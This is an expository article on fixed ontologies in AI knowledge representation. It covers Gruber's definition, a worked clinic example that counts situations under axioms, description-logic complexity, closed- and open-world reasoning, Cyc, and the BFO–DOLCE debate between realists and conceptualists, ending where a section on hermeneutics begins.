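# Fixed Ontologies and Open-Ended Interpretation in AI Knowledge Representation

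## What a formal ontology is and how it limits complexity

In artificial intelligence, a formal ontology is a vocabulary of classes and relations together with axioms, which are statements in a formal language that constrain how people and programs may use the vocabulary. A hospital's ontology might have the classes Patient and Clinician, the relation treats, and the axiom that no patient is a clinician. A program can use the ontology to draw conclusions from the hospital's records, detect records that contradict each other, and exchange data with other programs that use the same terms.

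The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what there is. Computer scientists borrowed it for an inventory of the things a program has to deal with in some area. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* traces such inventories back to the Tree of Porphyry, a diagram of categories named after a third-century Greek philosopher. It adds that the first programs to use a computational ontology were arguably the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Mycin, which stored specialists' knowledge as symbols and rules. Nobody used the term for them yet. Two problems motivated later work. Programmers who share a symbol tend to start using it for different things, and separate systems cannot exchange data unless their symbols correspond.

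An ontology keeps a program's task manageable because its designers decide in advance what kinds of things the program can represent. People mostly work out what a term covers when an odd case turns up, and that case may change how they use the term afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether a fixed list can replace this kind of interpretation, or works only because people keep interpreting the cases it doesn't cover.

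### Gruber's definition and the parts of an ontology

Most accounts start from Gruber's definition of an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", given in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993). A conceptualization is the collection of objects, concepts and relationships that someone presumes to exist in an area of interest. Gruber described it as an abstract, simplified view of the world that serves some purpose, so simplification is part of the definition. Gruber concluded that for a knowledge-based system, "what 'exists' is exactly that which can be represented". The article on ontologies in the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) lists Gruber's definition and a 1998 variant by Studer, Benjamins and Fensel as the two most cited. The variant adds that the specification must be formal and the conceptualization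 shared.

Gruber was thinking of an engineering problem in which someone wants to reuse another person's planning program or call it over a network. The two parties have to agree on what counts as a resource, whether time comes in points or durations, and what an event does to a resource, and an ontology records that agreement. A program commits to the ontology, in Gruber's sense, if its observable behaviour (the assertions it accepts and the answers it returns) stays logically consistent with the definitions. The program can store its knowledge in any form, and it need not be able to answer every query. Gruber also listed questions that common ontologies do not address. One of them, how terms can have definitions outside their context of use, is the subject of much of the later argument.

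A formal ontology has only a few kinds of parts. Individuals are particular things, such as Ana or ward 3. Classes are sets of individuals, and relations link individuals to one another, usually two at a time. Their names make up a finite vocabulary. *Theoretical Foundations of Defeasible Description Logics* (2019) builds its formal language from three finite sets of names, one each for classes, relations and individuals, with no name in more than one set. *An Algebra of Lightweight Ontologies* (2018) defines an ontology as a pair (V, Σ), where V is a finite vocabulary and Σ is a set of constraints stated in that vocabulary.

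In one of Gruber's example axioms, if one part of a device "connects" to another, then both are components and neither is a subpart of the other. Two components can meet these conditions without being connected, so the axiom restricts the use of "connects" without defining it.

People also use "ontology" more loosely, for glossaries, taxonomies, and knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between entities and often have no axioms. Software can check these for very few errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the only error a machine can find in a bare taxonomy is a cycle, where A is above B and B is above A. Ontologies also differ in generality. An upper ontology covers only very general categories, such as object and process, and specialised ontologies can extend it.

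### Two senses of "interpretation"

Gruber wrote that axioms constrain the interpretation of terms. This is true in the logical sense of "interpretation", which is quite different from the everyday sense.

A formal interpretation starts with a domain, which can be any collection of objects, and assigns each individual name an object in the domain, each class name a set of objects, and each relation name a set of pairs. *Using Description Logics for RDF Constraint Checking and Closed-World Recognition* (2014) explains that the meaning of a compound expression, such as "has exactly two friends", is built from the meanings of its parts, and that a model is an interpretation that makes all the axioms true. An ontology usually has many models, and a statement follows from the ontology exactly when it is true in all of them.

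Nothing in this definition requires the name Patient to refer to patients. The domain could instead be three companies, one of which has lent money to the other two. Clinician could stand for the lender, Patient for the borrowers, and treats for "has lent money to". The axiom that no patient is a clinician is true under this interpretation too, and a reasoning program would process it exactly as before.

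A receptionist at the clinic's front desk uses open-ended interpretation when she decides who counts as a patient. A healthy woman has come for a vaccination. A newborn has arrived with its mother, who has the appointment. A man is on the phone asking for his father's test results. To decide, the receptionist considers what the term is for at this desk today, instead of choosing from a list of possible meanings. She may settle on a use that nobody had thought of before.

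Arguments about ontologies often confuse the two senses of "interpretation". Axioms constrain interpretation only by shrinking a set of assignments, so they don't settle who counts as a patient in the next unusual case. Nor is it a flaw in the logic that interpretation never ends, since the logic allows infinitely many assignments for the same names. Gruber's software, Ontolingua, handled the two kinds of interpretation separately. Each definition had a passage of English for human readers and a set of formal sentences for the machine. Ontolingua translated the formal sentences and passed the English along, unparsed, as documentation.

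*Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (Guarino, 1998) tried to state how an ontology's axioms relate to the intended meanings of its terms. Its example is a table with blocks on it. When someone moves a block, the list of which blocks are above which changes, but the meaning of "above" stays the same. Guarino therefore treated the meaning as a function that returns the right list for every possible arrangement. The intended models are those that agree with such functions, and an ontology is a set of axioms whose models approximate the intended ones, usually with others included. An ontology can err by admitting unintended models or by excluding intended ones, faults that ontologists measure as precision and coverage respectively. Guarino thought that even an exact match would not describe what the words mean, since a set of intended models merely "excludes some absurd interpretations".

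### Three people in a clinic

An ontology with a fixed, finite set of individuals, classes and relations can distinguish only a finite number of situations. A small ontology might contain three people (Ana, Ben and Carla), two classes (Patient and Clinician) and one relation (treats). An atomic fact is the smallest thing anyone can state with these names. There are six possible atomic facts about class membership, one for each combination of person and class, and nine about treatment, one for each ordered pair of people, including each person paired with themselves. Each of these 15 facts can be true or false independently of the others, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible situations.

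With n individuals, c classes and r two-place relations, there are cn + rn² atomic facts and 2^(cn + rn²) situations. If there are ten people instead of three, the same tiny vocabulary allows 2¹²⁰ situations, about 1.3 × 10³⁶.

Counting this way assumes that the three names belong to three different people and that nobody else exists. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, called these the unique name assumption and the domain closure assumption, and argued that ordinary databases rely on both.

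Now add two axioms:

1. No one is both a patient and a clinician.
2. If x treats y, then x is a clinician and y is a patient.

We can count the possibilities that satisfy the axioms by assigning roles first. Axiom 1 lets each of the three people be a patient, a clinician or neither, which gives 27 ways to assign roles. Axiom 2 allows treatment only of a patient by a clinician. With p patients and k clinicians, there are pk clinician-patient pairs. In each pair, the clinician may or may not treat the patient, so there are 2 to the power pk possible patterns of treatment.

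| Roles | Ways to assign them | Patterns of treatment for each | Situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patients, or no clinicians, or neither | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| One patient, one clinician, one neither | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Two patients, one clinician | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient, two clinicians | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 27 | | 51 |

Together, the axioms leave 51 of the 32,768 situations, roughly one in 640. Axiom 1 alone would leave 13,824, and axiom 2 alone would leave 1,193.

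The reduction lets a program infer facts that nobody entered. If someone records only that Ana treats Ben, that rules out 46 of the 51 situations. Ana is a clinician and Ben is a patient in all five that remain, so the program can conclude both. It can conclude much less about Carla, who is a patient in two of the five, a clinician in two, and neither in one.

Then Ana, who treats Ben, falls ill, and Carla treats her. By axiom 2, Ana is a clinician because she treats Ben and a patient because Carla treats her, which axiom 1 rules out. This situation is not among the 51, and more information will not help, since both facts are correct and already known. A reasoning program given these facts can only report a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the program's other answers are worthless until someone removes a fact or an axiom. The staff could leave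 Carla's treatment of Ana off the record, or enter the sick Ana as a separate person, but then the records would no longer match the clinic. The axioms also exclude a nurse who bandages her own hand, although neither mentions self-treatment.

By Guarino's standard, an ontology approximates a conceptualization only if its models include every intended model. This ontology fails because anyone who runs a clinic intends to allow for sick doctors. The quick repair is to delete axiom 1, which raises the number of possible situations from 51 to 1,193. These include the sick doctor's, but also one in which all three people treat each other and themselves. A more careful author would say that people are patients in particular episodes of care, and that no one is both patient and clinician in the same episode. This works, but it requires a new class and more relations, and the author must anticipate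 that doctors get sick.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem as a choice between errors of commission, such as an axiom that implies the Earth is flat, and errors of omission, such as having no way to represent time. An ontology with only the categories Entity and Relation would commit its users to very few assumptions, but it would be nearly useless.

### Restricting the logic

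The clinic's axioms limit which situations are possible. To reduce computing time, a designer can also choose a weaker logic, which limits what anyone can state. The two kinds of limit are independent, and adding an axiom that rules out situations may well make reasoning slower.

In the clinic, a program could check all 32,768 cases. But most real ontologies put no limit on the number of individuals, and first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", is then only semi-decidable. If a set of axioms contains a contradiction, a theorem prover will find it in a finite time. If there is no contradiction, the prover may run forever, so the author of a consistent ontology may never get confirmation that it is consistent.

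Description logics are restricted logics, most of them fragments of first-order logic, for which a suitable program always stops with the right answer. They underlie OWL, the standard ontology language of the web. The program may still take too long to be useful. In the worst case, reasoning in OWL 2 DL, the main decidable version, can take a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ with the size n of the ontology. For logics of the EL family, the worst case grows only as a polynomial. *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing*, part of artint.info's online AI textbook, says that OWL 2 EL is designed for large biohealth ontologies. The clinic's two axioms can be written in OWL 2 EL, but the statement that every patient is either an inpatient or an outpatient cannot, because EL has no "or".

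In the 1980s, researchers were surprised by how simple a language could be and still make reasoning computationally hard. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a toy language with four operators. AND joins descriptions. SOME requires, for example, that a person have at least one child, while ALL might require that every child be a doctor. RESTR narrows a relation, such as from "child" to "male child". The task was subsumption, which means deciding whether everything that fits one description must also fit another.

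Without RESTR, a program can test subsumption easily. It flattens nested ANDs, gathers everything stated about the same relation and compares the two descriptions part by part, in time proportional to the square of their length. With RESTR, comparing part by part is no longer enough. A man whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors fits the description "person whose children are all doctors", but no single part of his own description matches it, so the program has to combine two parts. Brachman and Levesque showed that such combinations can encode propositional logic, by translating sentences into descriptions so that one sentence implies another exactly when the second description subsumes the first. Since a sentence implies a contradiction only if nothing can make it true, a fast method for subsumption would also be a fast method for testing whether sentences are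 satisfiable, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Brachman and Levesque called this effect a "computational cliff". It is hard to predict from how powerful an operator looks. Two operators that look more ambitious than RESTR, one for "at least n" and one for chains such as "child of a child", did not have this effect when Brachman and Levesque added both at once.

A year later, in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, the same two researchers argued more generally that a system that reasons automatically and correctly is either limited in the knowledge it can represent or unlimited in the effort it might need (Levesque and Brachman, 1985). How much this matters depends on how soon the answer is needed. A mathematician with an open problem may be content to let a theorem prover run for months, but a robot that has to find out whether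 it is raining before it goes outside cannot wait. They also argued that moving from formal notation to English does not help, because the problem arises in any language as expressive as first-order logic.

Their account of expressive power bears directly on fixed categories. In practice, they wrote, expressive power determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". A full first-order language lets someone record that John is not a student without recording what he is, or that Bill or George is Sue's parent without specifying which. Incomplete statements like these force a program to reason by cases. A table of courses and departments can't hold such statements, so a program using it only has to look up and count entries. On this view, simpler languages require less computation because whoever enters the data has already decided what a richer language would have left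 open.

Doyle and Patil objected in 1991 that a language weak enough to guarantee quick answers is too weak for general use, and that worst-case time is the wrong measure. Most ontologies now use description logics or something simpler, but a few large ones, including Cyc, use richer logics and rely on theorem provers that have become much better at avoiding the worst cases.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, weak languages leave more of each definition to human intuition, a drawback that complexity theory does not measure. People who write the definitions tend to underestimate how much they leave to intuition. The encyclopedia compares them to people who tap out the rhythm of a song and cannot believe that the listener does not recognise it, because they hear the tune in their heads. A weaker logic therefore reduces the computer's work partly by leaving it to people,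 who do it by open-ended interpretation and may not notice that they are doing it.

### Unknown facts and unnamed kinds

A reasoning program also needs a rule for handling information missing from its records. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two such rules. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats any statement it cannot derive as false. If an airline's database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program treats the flight as nonexistent. Under the open-world assumption, it treats such a statement as unknown.

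Reiter's school example shows how much closed-world and open-world answers can differ. There are four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. The open-world answer is no one, because the database contains no negative facts from which to prove this of any teacher. Without the closed-world rule, someone would have to enter all eight negative facts by hand to get the expected answers to queries like this, and in a realistic domain negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones.

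The closed-world rule presumes, as Reiter put it, that there are no gaps in our knowledge of the domain, and it can make a consistent database inconsistent. Suppose the clinic knows that Ana or Ben is a patient but not which. A program cannot derive that Ana is a patient, so it infers that she is not, and it does the same for Ben. Together, these inferences contradict what the clinic knows. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements all have a certain restricted form, which excludes statements like "Ana or Ben is a patient."

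OWL makes the open-world assumption because nobody on the web can assume that one file contains everything. According to artint.info, OWL assumes neither that knowledge is complete nor that two names refer to two different things. This can surprise people used to databases. Levesque and Brachman imagined a table that lists two computer science courses. A database would count two. First-order logic cannot determine the number from the listed facts alone, because both names might refer to the same course and there might be courses that nobody listed.

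If the clinic's only record is that Ana treats Ben, the closed-world rule allows just one situation, in which Carla is neither patient nor clinician. The open-world rule allows all five. OWL also drops the assumption that only three people exist, so the number of models is unlimited, because any number of unrecorded doctors may be treating any number of unrecorded patients.

Under the open-world assumption, an ontology's lists of facts and individuals may be incomplete, but its vocabulary is fixed. Suppose that Carla is the clinic's pharmacist. The ontology can leave it unknown whether she is a patient, or record that she is neither a patient nor a clinician, but it cannot describe her role any further. It therefore cannot distinguish the case in which she is a pharmacist from one in which she is visiting a friend, even if we add more facts about who treats whom.

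This restriction is weaker than it may sound, because names can be combined. As Gruber stressed, a finite vocabulary yields a large number of sentences, and a description logic can build classes that have no name of their own, such as clinicians who treat no one. The restriction applies only to kinds that no combination of existing names can describe, such as Pharmacist. Anyone with access to the file can add that class. The vocabulary then has three classes, there are 18 possible atomic facts about the three people, and the program can reason about pharmacists. But the program cannot add the class by inference, whatever the setting of the open-world rule.

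Ontology designers take such steps all the time. The textbook at artint.info describes an ontology for a program that searches for places to rent, with the class "living unit", roughly the set of rooms that people who live together occupy. The designer eventually has to decide whether a single room for rent in a house is a living unit, and whether part of a shared room is. Until someone decides, the program has no basis for reasoning about these cases. According to the textbook, such boundary cases tend to come up unforeseen and become clearer as people revise the ontology.

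## The case for fixing the categories in advance

People who build ontologies keep finding cases that don't fit their categories. Many still prefer to fix the categories first because they think leaving them open causes worse problems. They expect that programs would misread one another's data, nobody could check a long chain of reasoning, and the categories would depend on whatever people happened to have in mind.

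### Programs that exchange data

People build ontologies partly to prevent what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls concept drift, the gradual change in how programmers use a shared symbol. Suppose the clinic's appointment software marks as a patient anyone whom a clinician has examined. Later somebody adds a billing program that uses the same mark for anyone who has received an invoice, including a father who paid for his son's vaccination. Both programs run without an error message, but the clinic's count of its patients is now wrong. A shared ontology would have given the second programmer a definition to look up. If the ontology had an axiom that every patient has been examined, a program using the closed-world rule could also have flagged the father's record.

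The other motive is to let separate systems use each other's data. In *Ontology*, Smith (2012) describes a Tower of Babel problem, in which two databases may use the same label with different meanings or different labels with the same meaning. Resolving these differences pair by pair becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. If each of ten systems has to read the others' data directly, programmers need 90 translators, one for each ordered pair. If every system translates into and out of one shared ontology, they need only 20. For 10,000 systems, they need almost 100 million translators without a shared ontology and 20,000 with one.

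*The DoD/IC Ontology Working Group* (Limbaugh and Rohr, 2024), a presentation on American defence and intelligence data, gives the example of someone who searches for "fighter jet" and gets an article about a jet of water shooting out of a sewer, but misses one about an F-22 Raptor. A search engine connected to an ontology could find the F-22 and the MiG-29 listed under "fighter jet" and search for those too. The example is somewhat less persuasive now, because a current language model would make the connection without an ontology. The clinic's wrong count is a more serious kind of failure because nobody notices it.

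A good glossary can't replace formal axioms because, according to the encyclopedia, a machine can't determine whether two definitions in ordinary language conflict. People have to read them, resolve the ambiguities and work out how they apply. The more detailed and formal a specification is, the more likely it is to prevent conflicting readings. A suspected conflict between two ways of describing the world remains a hypothesis until someone proves a contradiction, and then the parties know exactly what they have to settle. When an ontology's meaning is supposed to be entirely in the logic, the encyclopedia describes any human intuition that the axioms miss as "a bug or omission to be rectified". On this view, open-ended interpretation is a sign that the ontology is unfinished and needs more axioms.

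*Consistency Is Not Coherence* (Rovai, 2026), a study of two British standards, provides a good test of this argument. Defence and security systems use the Information Exchange Standard (IES) to exchange statements about people, events and places. The Higher Quality Data Model (HQDM) underlies the National Digital Twin, a project to connect data about the built environment. Both have a class called "event". An IES event lasts for some time and has participants, whereas an HQDM event is an instant and has no participants. The IES class properly corresponds to HQDM's "activity". Two established matching programs and two language models all treated the two "event" classes as the same.

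Rovai started from a hand-compiled list of 13 close matches between the standards and had a reasoning program treat each match as an exact equivalence. The merged ontology passed the usual test, which checks only that it has a model. But 100 IES classes, including Witness and ArrestingOfficer, could no longer have any members, so the first record of a witness would have produced a contradiction. The cause was a single link to an HQDM class that was already faulty. Rovai then had the program try weaker links, such as "every IES entity is an HQDM individual" without the converse, and keep only those that caused no such problem. The program also gave the reason for each link it rejected. For example, activities are individuals in HQDM, so equating its individuals with IES entities would have made every arrest an entity, and in IES no event can be an entity.

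No glossary could have exposed these conflicts mechanically, which supports the encyclopedia's claim. Yet HQDM was already in a formal language, and 39 of its 229 classes could not have any members even before anyone linked it to another standard. The people who compiled the list were also able to mark the two "events" as a trap because they understood what each standard meant by the word. Formal detail then made it possible to check their judgement.

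### Reasoning that people can inspect

Programs that agree on their terms may still lack the knowledge to reason sensibly with them. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) described an attempt, begun in 1984, to supply this knowledge by writing axioms by hand. Much of it is knowledge that nobody would think to write down, for example that people eat only when they are awake, or that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias omit such facts, because writers assume that readers already know them, and stating them would be "confusing or insulting".

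Readers use common-sense facts to work out what a sentence means. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat concluded that a program needs common sense before it can understand text, and so cannot get its common sense from text. He thought that statistics about which words occur together would not help, and that the only solution was to write roughly a million axioms by hand and let the program learn the rest.

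Lenat was wrong about statistics, since language models that learn from text now resolve pronouns like these easily. People must therefore reveal much of their unstated common sense when they write about other things. The case for explicit axioms now depends more on the argument that people should be able to check how a program reached its conclusion.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) listed 16 abilities that an AI system should have before people trust it where mistakes have serious consequences. The first is explanation, which means that anyone should be able to keep asking "why?" until they reach the system's basic premises, and to see where each premise came from. Lenat and Marcus admitted that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but thought it normal in science and reasonable for decisions about a family's healthcare.

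Several other abilities on the list concern reasoning. The system should deduce, generalize from examples, draw analogies and look for the best explanation of what it observes. It should recognize that "Every Swede has a king" involves one king while "Every Swede has a mother" involves many mothers, and handle nested attitudes, such as Ukraine's hope that the United States believes that Putin plans something. It should also weigh arguments for and against, assess how well it performs various tasks, and withdraw an earlier answer when new information undermines it. Everyone affected by its ethical principles should be able to inspect them. Lenat and Marcus added practical requirements, such as adequate speed and broad knowledge.

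One of their examples shows what they meant by an explanation. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six general premises:

1. People love their children.
2. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
3. People smile when something makes them happy.
4. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.
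6. A daughter is a child of her parent.

To prove that the person is smiling, the program assumes that they are not and combines premises two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The list of steps explains the conclusion, and someone who doubts it can say which premise they reject.

This kind of reasoning needs terms with fixed meanings. The program gets from the first premise to the second because both contain the relation "loves". If the word meant duty in one premise and affection in the other, the program would still combine them, and every step would look correct. A person might notice the shift and reconsider, but the program can't, so someone has to settle how each term is used before the inference starts. Cyc's builders added terms as they needed them, but Lenat's argument requires only that terms keep the same meanings while the program reasons with them.

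Fixed categories also reduce the number of rules people have to write. A program could store a separate rule that no moose is a mouse, but covering every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take on the order of 100 million rules. Cyc's builders instead used the biologists' existing classification and added one rule telling the program to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

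The conclusions are not certain, however, because most of Cyc's premises hold only by default. Parents usually love their children, for example, but some do not. Lenat and Marcus warned that a long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error, and Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold together only about 37% of the time. Because the chain is explicit, though, someone can find the bad step.

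Cyc also had to trade completeness for speed, as Levesque and Brachman would have predicted for such an expressive language. Its general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and relied on some 1,100 specialized programs, each fast at one kind of problem. As a result, Cyc could miss conclusions that followed from its axioms.

Lenat and Marcus wanted to combine Cyc with language models, not replace them. They thought that Cyc's knowledge was often too narrow, its English too poor and its reasoning too slow, while a chatbot could talk about nearly anything at conversational speed but could not soundly explain its answers. They suggested five ways to combine the two. Cyc could check what a language model produced, generate unstated truths for it to train on, derive new consequences from a conversation, and supply explanations. The language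 model could translate ordinary text into candidate axioms. An early trial of the last idea, with GPT-3, went badly. The model translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into a formula that wrongly made the date the agent of the touching.

In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical analysis had found many correlations between patients' genetic mutations and their diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a causal chain behind each one, for instance from a mutation through a protein and a series of reactions to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implied something else that researchers could check in the patients' records, such as slightly raised levels of vitamin D. Cyc needed its categories to explain a correlation, although the statistical method had found the correlations without them.

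The chatbot mistakes that Lenat and Marcus reported date from 2023 and are poor evidence about current systems. One chatbot told them that Romeo commits suicide, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Lenat and Marcus's demand for premises that people can inspect does not depend on such mistakes, because a medical decision may need to be justified even if the system that made it is nearly always right.

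### Categories that follow the world

Both arguments so far apply to any shared categories, even categories of things that don't exist. An ontology of ghosts could be free of concept drift and contradictions. Smith, a philosopher who has led the development of one of the most widely used upper ontologies, thinks it is a mistake to be this permissive. Gruber's definition of an ontology as the specification of a conceptualization does not distinguish between a scientist's concept of a virus, a worshipper's concept of salvation and a storyteller's concept of a dragon. Under Smith's alternative, ontological realism, an ontology should represent the kinds of things that really exist, and natural science is the best guide to what those are.

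Part of Smith's objection to Gruber is that if only what the system represents exists, the people in a database are "denatured surrogates", with a sex, a date of birth and a marital status but no other properties. Smith compares them to a Hamlet who is neither bald nor not bald because the play never mentions his hair. The clinic's ontology had no class for pharmacists, but for a realist Carla is a pharmacist anyway and the ontology is incomplete.

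Smith also argues on practical grounds that ontologies that correctly describe the same world should fit together, because true descriptions of it cannot contradict each other. Conceptualizations may not fit together, because some contain errors, myths or hype. Smith suggests that early attempts at a common upper ontology failed partly because their builders treated all domains alike, and so looked for something that true and false theories had in common.

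Smith admits that no instrument detects truth, so to decide which categories are real, ontologists have to rely mainly on the work of scientists and proceed by criticism, testing and amendment. Smith's essay *Ontology and Information Systems* compares ontology to physics or chemistry, where researchers may well reject tomorrow what they accept today. Realists therefore expect to revise their categories, and regard each revision as correcting an error. People who classed whales as fish were mistaken, even if everyone at the time agreed with them. The realist principle quoted in *Proposed actions are no actions* includes the aim that ontologies should "keep pace with advances in empirical research". On this view, fixing a category in advance means committing to a claim that may turn out to be false. In concept drift, by contrast, the use of a term changes without any new discovery.

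Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), the upper ontology developed under Smith's leadership, first divides everything into continuants and occurrents. *The Common Core Ontologies* (2024), which describes more specific ontologies that extend BFO, explains that occurrents extend over time and have temporal parts, such as the beginning and end of a meal. Continuants have no temporal parts, but endure through time and take part in occurrents. For example, Ana is a continuant and is wholly present at every moment of her life, whereas an operation on her is an occurrent, and only part of it is going on at any moment.

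BFO divides continuants into three classes. *Capabilities* (2024) uses a baseball as an example. The ball is an independent continuant because it does not depend on anything else for its existence. Its mass and shape are specifically dependent continuants because they could not exist without that ball. Generically dependent continuants are patterns that someone can copy, which need some bearer but no particular one.

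The word "prescription" shows why a hospital might want these distinctions. It can mean a sheet of paper, the text on the paper, or a doctor's act of prescribing. In BFO, the paper is an independent continuant, the text is a generically dependent continuant, and the act is an occurrent. Continuants and occurrents are disjoint, so nothing can be both. If one hospital's database treats prescriptions as sheets of paper and another's treats them as acts, a program that equates the two will find a contradiction instead of counting them together without warning.

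### The conceptualist reply

*Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* explains that realists and conceptualists disagree about the categories into which people divide the world. Realists hold that these categories are universals, which exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, while conceptualists hold that they are concepts, which depend on social agreement. Conceptualists do not deny that the world itself exists independently of our minds.

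The main upper ontology on the conceptualist side is DOLCE. In *DOLCE*, Borgo, Ferrario, Guarino and colleagues (2023) write that the ontology's purpose is to make explicit the conceptualizations people already have. Natural language, human cognition and social practices influence its categories, which mostly concern things of everyday size. For example, DOLCE can treat a statue and its clay as two things in the same place, because the clay existed before the statue and can outlast it. The distinction is important to an owner or an insurer, although a physicist weighing the statue would find only one lump of matter.

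DOLCE also handles the sick doctor well. It treats roles as social concepts that classify people, and a person can play several at once. Ana can be both a clinician and a patient without contradiction, unless someone adds an axiom against it.

In practice, DOLCE and BFO look much alike. DOLCE's top categories include endurants, such as a person or a table, and perdurants, such as a tennis match, which correspond closely to BFO's continuants and occurrents. Conceptualists such as Borgo and colleagues accept that the categories may change with scientific knowledge or social consensus, but they also emphasize that DOLCE has stayed stable for twenty years, so people can rely on it when they connect other ontologies. The two sides disagree about what makes a category correct, but both want to settle the categories before a program uses them.

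Guarino is hard to place on either side. Smith wrote that Guarino's group worked in a way close to realism. Kassel (2025), in *Fundamental choices in Epistemic Foundational Ontology*, attributes to Guarino the view that concepts are abstract entities, distinct from the ideas in any particular person's mind. Kassel goes further than either of them and builds an ontology out of objects of thought. The objection to realism is that it requires the same universal to be present in countless individuals. Many philosophers find this unbelievable, and it fits badly with a strong trend in the philosophy of biology against the idea that species have essences. Kassel then has to explain how different people can share a category, and appeals to naming, pointing and schooling, which make people's ideas similar enough for them to communicate.

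Science may also help less than realists hope, especially with the most general categories. BFO classifies a person as a continuant. The two British standards that Rovai studied treat a person as extended in time as well as space, with childhood as one part of the person. When Rovai linked the IES class for people and other lasting things to BFO's "material entity", 101 IES classes could no longer have any members. Linking it to BFO's "history", which is a kind of occurrent, caused no problems. A person in IES therefore corresponds to the history of a person in BFO. Philosophers have debated for decades which description is right, and it is hard to think of an observation that would persuade either side to change its view.

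*A Husserlian ontology of the science of physics* (2026) finds that BFO comes close to classifying the entities of the common-sense world, but questions whether it is a top-level ontology, given mathematics and quantum physics. If BFO fits common sense better than it fits physics, realists have ended up near the everyday categories that DOLCE's designers set out to describe.

### Social and disputed categories

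Realism gives the least guidance where people create the categories themselves. Smith concedes that many ontologies describe domains that exist by administrative decree. In these domains, the ontologist's task is to meet the client's specification, and matching an independent reality matters little. Smith also allows that ontologists may have to look beyond natural science when they deal with societies, institutions and artefacts.

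An example that Smith takes from Guarino shows how difficult such domains can be. American and international accounting standards assign the same costs to different categories, depending on tax law and accounting rules. When Smith wrote, nobody had found an algorithm to convert financial statements from one standard to the other, because too much depended on changing case law and accountants' judgement. Smith argues that ontologists should look past both sets of categories to the people and transactions they describe, since only these can connect the two. The clinic could similarly record that a man phoned, that a laboratory had tested his father's blood, and that the father had not come in. Each institution could then apply its own rule for "patient" to these facts. But realism doesn't settle which rule the clinic should adopt, which was the receptionist's question.

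Disputed scientific categories raise a related difficulty. *Challenges in Realism-Based Ontology Design*, a case study of an ontology for theories about motivation and learning, points out that scientific theories rarely make claims outside their own domain, let alone about categories as general as BFO's. A theory of motivation may never specify whether motivation is a quality, a disposition or a process, so the ontologist has to decide. If two theories disagree about what motivation is, realism implies that they can't both be right, but an ontologist may need a class for motivation before psychologists settle the matter.

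*Adding a Little Reality to Building Ontologies for Biology* extends the point to natural science. It argues that realism is a truism if it only means that ontologies should agree with experiments and observations, and gives no guidance on how to build an ontology if it means that categories exist independently of minds. This seems slightly too harsh, since a rule to consult scientists before colleagues does exclude some categories. Some social and behavioural scientists also find the realist approach useful, and *Ontologies relevant to behaviour change interventions* calls it an important principle of good practice. Still, *Benchmarking Ontologies* compares the way research communities produce shared ontologies to the work of a standards committee or a business negotiation, which is roughly what a conceptualist would expect.

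### Who has adopted Basic Formal Ontology

BFO has spread widely regardless. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (2024) reports that more than 600 open-source ontology projects use it. BFO is the designated upper ontology of the OBO Foundry, which coordinates ontologies in biology and medicine, and the basis of the Industrial Ontologies Foundry.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published BFO as part 2 of their standard for top-level ontologies on 30 November 2021. The summary by ISO/IEC (2021) describes it as a resource for exchanging information among different kinds of systems. This is the engineers' argument for an ontology, and it does not depend on whether universals exist. *Semantic Data for Humanities and Social Sciences (SDHSS)* (2024) lists DOLCE and a third ontology, TUpper, as parts of the same standard, so ISO did not choose realism over its rival.

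In the United States, the chief data officers responsible for defence and intelligence agreed in early 2024 to use BFO and the Common Core Ontologies as "baseline standards" for formal ontologies, according to Gambini (2024), writing for Smith's university. It is less clear how binding this is. Gambini reports that engineering projects in all the agencies will rely on BFO, but Limbaugh and Rohr, who led a session on the agencies' joint ontology working group that February, wrote that the group makes recommendations and does not seek to dictate compliance. The group's terms of reference, which senior data officials signed in April 2023, provide for voluntary best practices and let data specialists represent knowledge however suits their local mission.

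The engineers' association IEEE is working on a standard for the Common Core Ontologies, along with general requirements for ontologies at the same middle level of generality. It authorized work on the requirements in September 2022. As of April 2026, that project, the *Standard for Requirements for a Mid-Level Ontology and Extensions*, was still active, and the working group had no approved standards.

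## The case that interpretation cannot be written down in advance

Realists and conceptualists both expect experts to agree on the categories and write them down. Other critics think experts can write down only part of what people rely on when they apply a category. Their argument comes from hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation.

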